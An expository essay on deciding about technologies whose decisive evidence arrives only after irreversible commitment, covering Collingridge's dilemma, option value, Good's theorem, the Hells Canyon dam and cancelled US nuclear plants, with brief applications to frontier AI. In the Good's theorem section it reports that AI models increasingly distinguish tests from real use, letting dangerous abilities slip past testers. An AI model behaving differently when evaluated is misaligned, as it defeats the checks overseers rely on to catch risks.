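# Deciding on technologies whose key evidence arrives only after irreversible commitment

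## The decision problem and its basic tools

For some technologies, the most important evidence arrives only after someone has committed to them. A utility learns what a new type of reactor costs by building one. An AI company learns what a large model can do by paying to train it, and learns what the public will do with it by releasing it. By then the decision is hard or impossible to undo. Economists and philosophers have studied such choices for decades, mostly about energy and the environment. The tools they developed now also apply to frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time.

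The decision-maker can commit now, wait, or pay for a test first. The choice is easy for an ordinary purchase such as a car, because a test drive is cheap and settles most of what matters to the buyer. It is harder when waiting reveals little, small tests predict full-scale results badly, and the step that would settle the question is also an irreversible commitment. A commitment is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can undo it only at a large loss, either of money or of a state of the world such as an intact forest.

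### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, altering the design and use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see these harms but found them very hard to remove. Collingridge called the early lack of knowledge the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later difficulty of change the "control horn".

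The technology becomes entrenched between the two stages. Other technologies are built around it, so changing it means changing them too, and people acquire an interest in keeping it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features Collingridge treated as warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, among other projects.

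Collingridge advised people to prefer corrigible decisions, those in which they can discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain that when nobody knows in advance what a correction would cost, this means choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money. Collingridge did not expect prediction to help. He held that people at the early stage act under ignorance and cannot even list the possible outcomes, so they cannot maximise expected gain.

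Croy raises a good objection to this. Corrigibility costs money, and how much of it to buy depends on how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which people have to predict. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution any more than the cost of the pollution itself. Under complete ignorance there would be no reason to favour the flexible path. Croy thinks that for most technologies, people can predict some things with some reliability. If so, it makes sense to put numbers on those predictions, even rough ones, and to keep Collingridge's dilemma in mind when deciding how far to rely on them. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) also note, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, that Collingridge never says very precisely what counts as "early" and "late".

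Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a fairly small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. They have struggled with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well. The article adds that regulation typically lagged behind the harm and then caught up, which works only if nothing collapses or changes irreversibly in the meantime.

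*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" facing governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early can entrench rules that do not work. The story of the car leaves out the possibility that a premature safeguard can also become a commitment that is hard to reverse.

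### Expected value, discounting and updating

Take an invented technology. If it works out, it brings a net benefit of 100, in whatever unit suits the case. If it goes badly, it brings a net loss of 120. The decision-maker thinks the good outcome has probability 0.6 and the bad one 0.4. The expected value of committing is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

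Staying out is worth 0, so someone who has to choose now, with no further evidence, should commit. It is a close call. The expected value reaches zero when the probability of success falls to 120/220, or about 0.545. (Expected utility is the same sum, with each outcome measured by how much it matters to the decision-maker instead of in money.)

Costs and benefits usually fall in different years, and discounting makes them comparable by converting them to present values. At a yearly rate *r*, an amount *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. Net present value is the sum of discounted expected benefits minus the sum of discounted expected costs. In HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which British officials use to appraise public projects, the standard rate as of February 2026 was 3.5% above inflation. At that rate, a benefit of 100 is worth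 about 71 today if it arrives in ten years and about 36 if it arrives in thirty. Distant harms are discounted at the same rate, so the choice of rate matters a great deal when a loss would last for generations.

The simple rule of accepting any project with a positive net present value compares committing now with never committing, and leaves out the possibility of deciding later with better information. Economists call the gain from keeping that possibility open quasi-option value.

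To use later information, the decision-maker needs a way to revise the probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E*:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose a test of the hypothetical technology gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the technology is good or bad. A favourable result has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, of which 0.48 comes from cases where the technology is good. A favourable result therefore raises the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, about 0.86, while an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.12/0.44, about 0.27.

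### Lost money and lost states of the world

A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that nobody can recover. It is the same under every remaining option, so it should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a firm has spent 90 on a plant, needs another 40 to finish it, and expects the finished plant to bring in 30. The firm should stop, because finishing would increase its loss from 90 to 100. Continuing because the 90 would otherwise be wasted is the sunk-cost fallacy.

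Now suppose that the finished plant would bring in 60. The firm should spend the remaining 40 to finish it, for a gain of 20, even though the project as a whole loses 70 and nobody would start it again knowing what they know now. Past spending matters here because it has left a half-built plant that needs only 40 more. So a large commitment can keep people in a bad project even when nobody commits a fallacy. The firm should weigh the 90 before spending it, while it can still avoid the whole cost.

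The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* distinguishes spending that nobody can recover, such as investment in a fishing fleet with no other use, from irreversible effects on the world, such as the loss of a forest. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. For example, a cleared primary forest may grow back as a secondary one that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

An investor who puts in 90 can lose at most 90, and stopping ends the loss. Damage to the world has no such limit, may continue after the project stops, and often falls on people who had no say in the decision. In AI, a disappointing training run mostly wastes money. Releasing open weights, which means publishing a model's learned parameters for anyone to download, is different because nobody can recall the copies. It has to offer some extra expected benefit, called a reversibility premium, over a release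 that the developer could reverse.

Irreversibility is not always a reason to wait. The OECD gives the example of climate change. Delaying action avoids unrecoverable spending on emission cuts that might turn out to be unnecessary, but the warming that builds up during the delay may also be irreversible. A rule of avoiding irreversible steps can't settle this choice, so the decision-maker has to compare the size and likelihood of both losses.

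### What evidence is worth

Go back to the invented technology and suppose that the decision-maker can learn for certain, before committing, how it will turn out. With probability 0.6 the news is good and she commits, gaining 100. With probability 0.4 the news is bad and she stays out, at 0. The choice is now worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

Without the knowledge, it was worth 12. The difference of 48 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the evidence instead of before. She should pay at most 48 for the evidence, and no study of this question can be worth more to her, because no study can do better than certainty. All of the 48 comes from the bad case, which has probability 0.4 and in which knowing saves her a loss of 120.

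The 80% test is worth less. She commits only after a favourable result, which gives an expected value of 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 = 38.4, so the test adds 26.4. A test that is right only 55% of the time adds nothing, because evidence is valuable to a decision only if it might change the choice. An unfavourable result would lower her probability of success from 0.6 to about 0.551, still just above the break-even point of 0.545, and she would commit anyway.

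If the same perfect knowledge arrives only after full commitment, it is worth nothing to this decision. The decision maker has already committed, at an expected value of 12, and has no choice left that the knowledge could change. It may still be worth a lot to the next person who faces a similar decision. Being able to abandon a failing technology would restore part of the knowledge's value. If doing so cut the loss from 120 to 50, committing first and learning afterwards would have an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40.

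### Good's theorem

In the example, evidence before the choice was sometimes useless but never harmful. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally for an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the act with the highest expected utility. For such a person, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let $H_i$ be the possible states of the world, $E_k$ the possible results of an observation, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of act $j$ in state $i$. Then

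$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, she looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks one act to cover all results. Looking first cannot do worse in expectation, because she can still pick that same act every time, and it does strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result. Similar arguments predate Good's. Torsell traces one to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Ramsey (1990) had proved much the same thing in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note that stayed in an archive for decades after his death.

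The proof needs several conditions, and philosophers have found cases that break each of them. The information must be free, and Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that this rules out costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money. Getting it must also not change the outcomes of the available acts. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography first learns the villain's name, which spoils the novel. Wheeler reports the standard Bayesian reply that such exceptions conceal a cost of learning, and that seems fair for the crime novel.

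Another condition, harder to explain away, is that the possible observations must exclude one another, so that the observer can tell exactly which one she has made. Ahmed and Salow imagine a glance at an unmarked clock with sixty positions, where the eye can be off by one. If the hand points to 53, the observer can narrow it down only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident of an even number and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on "even", which she loses. At every even position, she bets on "odd" and loses in the same way. Since she can work this out beforehand, she does better not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that it is disputed whether perception works like this.

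Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free, which is usually false in decisions about technology. When the evidence comes only with full commitment, getting it means risking everything at stake. The theorem also assumes an ideal Bayesian, and real institutions fall short of that. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release. An ideal Bayesian would allow for this and treat a clean result as weak evidence. A company that takes the result at face value may make a worse decision than it would have made with no test, and Good's theorem does not rule this out.

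### Three ways evidence can arrive

Sometimes the evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone commits, as when biologists survey the forest or laboratory research advances. This is learning by waiting, and it delays the benefits. If the perfect answer about the invented technology took ten years to arrive and delayed the benefits by as long, the 60 would shrink to about 42.5 at the Treasury's discount rate, which is still far better than 12. But as the OECD puts it, there is nothing to gain from delay when it cannot resolve the ignorance.

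In other cases people can learn only by doing, but a partial commitment is enough, such as a pilot plant, a smaller training run, or a release to a few hundred users. The 80% test could be such a pilot, worth running at any cost below 26.4. A pilot's value depends on how well it predicts the full-scale result and on whether the people in charge will stop if the pilot goes badly. Staged funding is meant to ensure that they do.

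Sometimes only full commitment can produce the evidence, because the effects do not appear at small scale or in a test setting. Waiting or running a pilot then cannot answer the question in time. The decision-maker has to rely on her prior probabilities, the size of the loss if they are wrong, and whatever she can do beforehand to make the step easier to reverse. The nine cases that follow, four from energy and the environment and five from frontier AI, differ mainly in which of these ways of getting evidence is available.

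## A dam in Hells Canyon and the value of waiting

In the late 1950s, American power companies proposed a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, where the Snake River runs between Idaho and Oregon. Building it would permanently flood part of the canyon. Leaving the river alone meant giving up some cheap electricity, but a dam could still be built later. Economists developed the theory of the value of waiting to analyze choices like this one, and some of them studied this proposal.

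### The fight over the dam

The U.S. Supreme Court recounts the early history in *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967). Two groups wanted a licence: Pacific Northwest Power, a venture of four private companies, and the Washington Public Power Supply System. In November 1960, the Department of the Interior asked the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, to put off the decision while the department's biologists and engineers worked out whether salmon and steelhead trout, which swim up the river to spawn, could get past the proposed dams. There was reason to think the delay would do little harm, because a treaty with Canada would supply enough power in the meantime.

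The Commission held its hearings anyway and in 1964 gave the licence to Pacific Northwest. The Court sent the case back in 1967. It held that the Commission had never properly examined whether the federal government should build the dam itself, and it also raised the question of "whether any dam should be constructed".

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified in the new hearings. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) then published the analysis in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. A conventional study would have assumed that the dam would save about 2.9 million dollars every year of its life compared with the next cheapest source of power. But other power plants wear out sooner than dams, and more efficient ones replace them, so the dam's advantage shrinks. Allowing for this reduced the gross benefits by only 5 to 11%, but it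 reduced the net present value by about half, because the net benefit was a small difference between two large costs. At a discount rate of 9%, the dam was worth 13.8 million dollars.

They argued that the wild canyon would become more valuable because more people with higher incomes would want wilderness, and nobody could make another Hells Canyon. They couldn't put a price on everything the canyon offered, so they calculated how much preservation would have to be worth in its first year to match the dam. The amount was $80,122 in their central case, which assumed that the number of visits people wanted to make would grow by 10% a year at first and the price they would pay would grow by 5% a year. They then added up the value of the fishing and hunting that the dam would displace, including 84,000 days of angling at $5 a day, and got $895,000, eleven times the amount needed. When they varied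 the discount rate and the growth rates, the amount needed never rose above $147,422.

The argument depends heavily on growth in demand. Without growth, preservation would need to be worth about 1.2 million dollars a year to match a 13.8 million dollar dam, so 895,000 dollars would fall short. But steady growth of about 2.5% a year would have been enough, far below the rate assumed in the analysis. The values per day were also judgements, because nobody had done systematic demand studies, but with an elevenfold margin they could have been badly off without changing the result.

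Congress settled the matter before the Commission did, passing *Public Law 94-199* (1975), which created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and barred the Commission from licensing any new dam inside it. The law also cancelled the Asotin Dam, which an earlier law had authorised further downstream.

James Cannon's *S. 322* (1975), a set of papers he put before President Ford as his adviser, shows what the country was giving up. The full project would have produced as much power each year as 18 million barrels of oil, and a scaled-down version as much as 11 million. The power industry estimated that a coal plant to match the smaller version would need about $500 million more in capital. The Commission urged a veto, citing a regional power shortage. The Federal Energy Administration, whose job was energy supply, nevertheless supported the ban on the dam because the canyon was unique.

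The industry's estimate of 500 million dollars is far above the 13.8 million in the 1972 study. Fuel prices had jumped after the 1973 oil embargo. Raising the required first-year benefit in proportion gives nearly 3 million dollars, about three times the recreation benefit that Fisher and colleagues had counted. The industry had an interest in a high figure, and the recreation total left out whatever they could not price, such as rare material for scientific research. Still, if the industry's estimate was roughly right, the elevenfold margin had disappeared within three years.

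Fisher and colleagues had treated the trends as known. In their model, the dam should be built "immediately, if at all", because its advantage over the wild canyon falls every year. Waiting has no value in such a model because it brings no new information. They did remark that people could revise a decision not to build if, for example, energy costs stopped falling. Flooding the canyon would be irreversible, but a later Congress can repeal even the ban, which was still in force in the U.S. Code's *Federal power and water resources projects* (2019). Valuing this freedom to revise requires a model in which the future is uncertain.

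### The two-period model

Two papers explained the value of waiting in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, wrote about developing natural areas, and the French economist Claude Henry independently published much the same idea. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model in a simple form.

A planner has a tract of wild land and two periods. In each she decides how much to develop, and she can't undo any development. She knows the benefits in the first period, $B_1$. The benefits in the second, $B_2$, depend on something unknown, $\theta$, such as the future value of the wild land. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so her best choice is always to develop everything (1) or nothing (0). If she develops everything now, the value is the same whether or not she later learns $\theta$, because she has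 no choice left:

$$V(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

If she preserves the land now, it matters whether she learns $\theta$ before the second period:

$$V_{\text{no news}}(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\; E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

$$V_{\text{news}}(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\; B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

With news, she can pick the better option in each case instead of the one that is better on average. The quasi-option value is the value of preserving with news minus its value without news, and by Good's theorem it is never negative. Learning raises the value of preserving and leaves the value of developing unchanged, so in this model it can only tip the decision towards preserving. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

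Take an invented canyon. A dam pays 10 in each period. The wild canyon pays 4 now, and later it pays either 30, with probability 0.4, or 2, with probability 0.6. A planner who preserves it now can still build later and collect 10 in the second period. Leaving out discounting, the three values are:

- Build now: 10 + 10 = 20
- Preserve, with no news to come: 4 + (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 2) = 17.2
- Preserve, with news before the second period: 4 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 22

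Building the dam now is worth 20. Waiting is worth 17.2 if the planner ignores the coming news and 22 if she expects it, so she builds in the first case and waits in the second. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 22 − 17.2 = 4.8. It comes from the case, with probability 0.6, where the canyon turns out to be worth only 2. Without news she would go on preserving it, but with news she builds the dam and gains 8 more.

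A positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify waiting. If the dam paid 13 in the first period instead of 10, building now would be worth 23, more than waiting, even though the quasi-option value would still be 4.8.

Fisher and Hanemann also tried the model on a partly real case, a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It is perennial, so breeders might use it to develop a maize that farmers need not replant every year. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any such benefit, up to 6.8 billion dollars, and a 90% chance that developing the land would pay, up to 7 billion. The expected future benefit was 0.76 billion dollars from preserving and 3.11 billion from developing. The quasi-option value was still 328 million dollars, so the planner should develop at once only if development's immediate benefits exceed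 those of preservation by more than that amount. The probabilities are invented, so we can infer little about the actual plant from the figure, but the example shows that waiting can be worth a lot even when development has a much higher expected benefit.

The model assumes that the planner will receive the new evidence whatever they do in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann defend this assumption for wild land, where the evidence comes from studying a species rather than from clearing its habitat. The assumption fails when evidence comes only from building, as with the cost of a new type of reactor. It also may not hold for AI, and a later section discusses how much developers can learn by waiting.

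### Two option values

In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply a related idea to business investment. They treat an investment opportunity as a real option, a right to invest that the firm need not use. One of their examples is a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal odds, and then stay there. The discount rate is 10%.

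If the firm invests now, it expects an average price of 200 every year, which is worth 2,200 today, so the net present value is 600. If it waits a year, it can invest only if the price rises. That is worth

0.5 × (3,000 − 1,600/1.1) = 773

Under the usual rule, the firm should invest now because doing so has a positive value of 600, but waiting is worth 173 more. Dixit and Pindyck call this difference the option value.

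Fisher argued in 2000 that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relation between them. The quasi-option value is the gain from new information for someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to wait, after subtracting what is lost by delaying.

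In the factory example, waiting a year and then investing without any news would be worth 545. The news adds about 227, which is the quasi-option value. Subtracting the delay's cost of about 55 leaves a Dixit-Pindyck value of 173, allowing for rounding. In the canyon example, the news adds 4.8 and preserving without news would lose 2.8 compared with building now, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 2. In both examples, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the ordinary value of information. The quasi-option value is larger because it is measured against waiting without news, even when the planner would not wait without news.

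Mixing up the two can lead to a wrong decision. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 now and pays either 4 or 0, with equal odds, so its net present value is 1. Delaying it by one period multiplies costs and benefits by a discount factor β, which is less than 1. The delayed project is worth β without news and 1.5β with news, so the quasi-option value is 0.5β. An analyst who compared 0.5β with 1 would always invest now, because she would leave out the β that the delayed project is worth even without news. She should wait whenever 1.5β is more than 1. At the British Treasury's discount rate of 3.5%, waiting is better if the news will arrive within about eleven years.

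### The bad news principle

In 1983 Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that only possible bad news affects the decision to wait. He called this the "bad news principle". In the factory example, if the good price next year were 1,000 instead of 300, the firm would earn that price whether it invested now or waited. Both options would be worth 3,500 more, and waiting would still be better by 173. If the bad price were 140 instead of 100, investing now would be worth 200 more, which would make it slightly better than waiting. The value of waiting would not change, because the firm still would not build after bad news.

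Waiting is valuable because it lets the firm avoid an investment it would regret. For someone deciding whether to build the dam, the bad news is that the canyon is worth 30. If the canyon's low value were 9 instead of 2, waiting for the news would still be worth 22, because she would still build the dam if the canyon turned out to have the low value. A worse possible failure may therefore be a reason to delay, but a larger possible success is not if the decision-maker would get it either way.

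### When learning does not favour caution

The irreversibility effect is less general than the two-period model suggests. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some of the results need modification when the planner can develop part of the land. Larry Epstein had shown in 1980 that the prospect of learning can even justify a larger irreversible step now.

Suppose a water manager has 100 units in a reservoir, and water used this year is gone. Next year one of two districts will have a drought and need 30 units, which he must send before the drought starts. If he won't know which one by then, he has to keep 60 units, 30 for each. If he will know, he needs to keep only 30. Better information lets him use 70 units now instead of 40, because he can send his whole reserve to the district that needs it.

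Epstein also gave sufficient conditions for the irreversibility effect to hold, as Attanasi and Montesano (2010) note in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found a more concrete condition in 2000. In their model, people consume something now and later, and its accumulated effects may turn out to be harmful. The prospect of better science makes it safer to consume more now, because people will be able to adjust to the findings, but it also makes holding back more valuable, because the findings may be bad.

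Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function *u*. Risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′, and prudence, which measures how much an uncertain future makes a person save, is −*u*‴/*u*″. For a widely used family of utility functions, the prospect of better science justifies consuming less now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must be below 1 to meet this condition. Many economists estimate that it is above 1, in which case consuming more now is optimal in the model. So anyone who argues that society should hold back because scientists will soon know more has to make a case about preferences as well as irreversibility.

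The value of keeping options open favours acting early when the irreversible harm comes from doing nothing, as it sometimes does. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that receives polluting nutrients. After the inflow stops, trout may take many years to return, or may never return because another species has replaced them. If the authorities control the pollution now, they can let it resume if they later learn that the lake was in no danger, but they can't bring the trout back if they do nothing and later learn that it was close to collapse.

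But the treatment plant costs money that nobody can recover. In a 1996 paper on pollutants that accumulate, such as greenhouse gases, Charles Kolstad compared the two opposing irreversibilities in the OECD's climate example, lasting emissions and sunk spending on abatement. In his model, the irreversibility of emissions affects today's choice only if the planner might later want to remove some of what she has already emitted, while sunk investment matters whenever she might later wish she had built less. Which matters more in practice depends on how bad the warming might be, how much of the abatement spending the planner could recover, and how soon she will learn.

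### Developing a little in order to learn

In 1984, Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, raised a different objection. They argued that if people can learn the effects of development only by developing, it is best to develop at least a small part of the land now, because leaving all of it untouched would produce no information.

Suppose that waiting brings no news in the invented canyon, but that developing a tenth of it reveals the value of the rest for certain. Developing a tenth is then worth 21.8, compared with 20 for developing everything and 17.2 for developing nothing. Developing a hundredth would be worth just under 22 if it revealed as much. According to Attanasi and Montesano, Fisher and Hanemann argued in their 1987 reply that if any amount of development reveals everything, the planner should choose either full development or the smallest possible amount. The prospect of information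 is therefore a reason to develop only enough for a minimal test.

Real tests seldom reveal everything at so small a scale. Attanasi and Montesano give the example of drilling for oil, where drilling deeper increases the chance of finding out whether there is any. Similarly, felling a few trees in a forest reveals less about whether a species will die out than felling many. Attanasi and Montesano therefore assume that the chance of learning rises with the amount developed. The "testing value" is the value this chance adds to the decision, beyond that of any information that would have arrived anyway.

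If developing a tenth of the invented canyon had only a 10% chance of giving an answer, it would be worth about 17.9, less than developing everything at once. The chance would have to be above 58% for the test to be the better choice. A developer who justifies partial development as an experiment therefore has to show how much it is likely to reveal, because otherwise it may just be the first part of the project.

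Attanasi and Montesano also find that the possibility of a test can lead to more preservation, because a planner who would otherwise develop everything may develop only part and keep the rest until the results are in. They were surprised to find that the testing value rises with the chance that news arrives without any development. One reason is that a planner who has kept part of the land can use news whether it comes from the test or arrives without development.

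A test of this kind was hardly possible in Hells Canyon, because flooding a small part of the canyon wouldn't show what the rest was worth. There was also little need for one, because biologists could study the salmon and economists could count the visitors before a dam was built.

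## Unfinished nuclear plants and costs learned by building

The cost of a nuclear plant was harder to study in advance than the value of Hells Canyon, because many of the difficulties appeared only during construction. By the end of 1982, American utilities had started dozens of plants whose costs were far above the original estimates, and they had to decide which ones to finish. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Robert Pindyck (1992) analyzed their position and showed that uncertainty about cost can be a reason to start a project or to wait, depending on its source.

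### The utilities' position

Utilities planned most of these plants when demand for electricity was growing by about 7% a year. From 1973 to 1982 demand grew by only 2.6% a year, while nuclear plants became much more expensive. In *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1984) compared costs in 1982 dollars, excluding interest. A typical plant finished in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity, and one finished in 1978 cost $1,020. For plants still under construction in 1983, utilities estimated costs of $840 to $3,540 per kilowatt.

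Part of the increase came from new safety rules and stricter quality control. A plant started in 1967 took about 3.5 hours of manual labour per kilowatt, while plants due in the mid-1980s took 21.6. Plants also took longer to build, from about five years for the earliest in the comparison to about ten for those that received permits between 1971 and 1974.

By the end of 1982, US utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. These figures come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency. Most of the early cancellations were of plants on which construction had not begun, and none of the 100 reactors was more than 27% complete.

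Decisions about plants further along were harder. Pindyck lists plants that utilities abandoned when they were anywhere from 5% to more than 90% complete. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Washington Public Power Supply System had invested $2.1 billion in a reactor that was 60% complete when it deferred the project indefinitely. Work on the Marble Hill plant in Indiana stopped in 1984, when the plant was 35% complete and an estimated $2.8 billion had been spent, according to Indiana Public Media.

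### Two kinds of cost uncertainty

Pindyck's technical uncertainty is about how much time, labour and material a project will take. An engineering study may settle some of this beforehand, but the firm learns most of it only by building. Input-cost uncertainty is about the prices of labour and materials, and about regulations that change how much of them the project needs. These prices and regulations can change whether or not the firm builds.

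Take a project that will pay 2.8 when it is finished. Its first phase costs 1. There is a 50% chance that this phase completes the project, and a 50% chance that the project needs a second phase costing 4. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the usual net present value is −0.2. But a firm that discovers it needs the second phase will not pay 4 to get 2.8. It will stop, having lost 1. The project is therefore worth

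−1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.4

and the firm should start. Waiting would be pointless, because no news arrives until the firm builds. The project is worth starting only because the firm can stop, since a firm that had to finish would expect to lose 0.2. The news must also come cheaply enough. If the first phase cost 1.5, the project would be worth −0.1 even with the right to stop. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman had found in 1981 that the early stages of a project can be worth paying for even when the whole project is not.

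In Pindyck's other example, a project pays 3.2 and costs 3 today. Next period the cost will either fall to 2 or rise to 4, with equal odds, and then stay there. Interest is zero. Investing now is worth 0.2. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls, which is worth

0.5 × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6

so it should wait, even though the project is already profitable. Waiting adds 0.4 here because the price will change without any action by the firm.

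Both projects have an expected cost of 3. Under the usual rule, the firm would reject the project it should start and accept the one it should delay. Real projects usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. In AI training, for example, chip prices change whatever a developer does, but some of a model's abilities become known only after training.

### The continuous model

Pindyck's full model replaces the two phases with continuous spending. Let *V* be the value of the finished project, *K* the expected cost of completing it from now on, *k* the most the firm can usefully spend in a year, and *r* the interest rate. If the cost is certain, the project takes *K*/*k* years, and the firm should go ahead if *K* is below the cut-off

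$$K^* = \frac{k}{r}\ln\left(1 + \frac{rV}{k}\right)$$

This is lower than *V*, because the firm pays the costs along the way and receives the value only at the end.

With uncertainty, the expected remaining cost changes over time according to

$$dK = -I\,dt + \beta\sqrt{IK}\,dz + \gamma K\,dw$$

where *I* is the rate of spending, and *dz* and *dw* are independent random shocks that average zero. The first term says that spending reduces the remaining cost. The second, with size *β*, is technical uncertainty. It vanishes when *I* is zero, so a firm that is not building learns nothing from it. The third term, with size *γ*, is input-cost uncertainty, which continues whether or not the firm spends anything. The best policy is to build at full speed while *K* is below a cut-off and to spend nothing while it is above.

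Technical uncertainty raises the cut-off. If it is the only kind and interest is zero, the cut-off is

$$K^* = \left(1 + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\right)V$$

When the standard deviation of the total cost is half the expected cost, *β*² is 0.4. The firm should then start a project even if its expected cost is up to 20% more than the finished project will be worth.

Input-cost uncertainty lowers the cut-off, usually by much more than technical uncertainty raises it. In one of Pindyck's calculations, the finished project is worth 10, and the cut-off is 8.9 when the cost is certain. If input costs vary with a standard deviation of 20% a year, the cut-off falls to 4.9, so the finished project must be worth about twice its expected cost. Technical uncertainty would raise the cut-off by half only if the standard deviation of the total cost were about as large as the expected cost. The effect is weak partly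 because the model spreads technical uncertainty evenly over the whole project. Pindyck notes that it may be much larger if the early phases settle most of the uncertainty, as the first phase does in his example.

### What the model implied for nuclear plants

Pindyck applied the model to conditions at the end of 1982, with all amounts in 1985 dollars. Given the price of other fuels, a kilowatt of finished nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000. The average utility expected it to cost $1,435. Plants took about ten years to build, so a utility could spend at most about $144 per kilowatt each year. The interest rate was 4.5% above inflation. If the cost were known for certain, the cut-off would be about $1,550 per kilowatt, and the average plant would be worth building.

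Pindyck estimated the uncertainties from quarterly surveys in which the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, collected the expected cost of each American nuclear plant. Technical uncertainty does not depend on time, so he measured it from differences between plants in the same year. The cost estimates for 1982 had a standard deviation of 46% of the mean. Known factors such as wages, region, plant size and the designers' experience explained part of this variation, leaving 17%. Pindyck used 17% and 46% as his low and high estimates of technical uncertainty.

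Input-cost uncertainty grows with time, so Pindyck measured it from yearly changes in the average cost estimate. Between 1977 and 1982 the average rose by about 11% a year after inflation, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 7% around that trend. But six years are too few to establish a trend. If utilities had reasonably expected increases of 5% a year, the standard deviation would have been 20%. Pindyck thought most of this uncertainty came from unpredictable changes in regulation rather than from prices.

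These estimates give the following cut-offs, in dollars per kilowatt:

| Technical uncertainty | No input-cost uncertainty | 7% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,550 | 1,251 | 867 |
| 17% of expected cost | 1,609 | 1,260 | 871 |
| 46% of expected cost | 1,881 | 1,293 | 887 |

The average plant, at $1,435, is worth starting in every row if there is no input-cost uncertainty, but waiting is better in every row under either estimate of that uncertainty. High technical uncertainty alone raises the cut-off by 21%, but it adds only about 3% once input costs vary by 7% a year. If utilities could have finished a plant in five years instead of ten, the middle figure would have risen from $1,260 to $1,397, but waiting would still have been better because the expected cost was higher.

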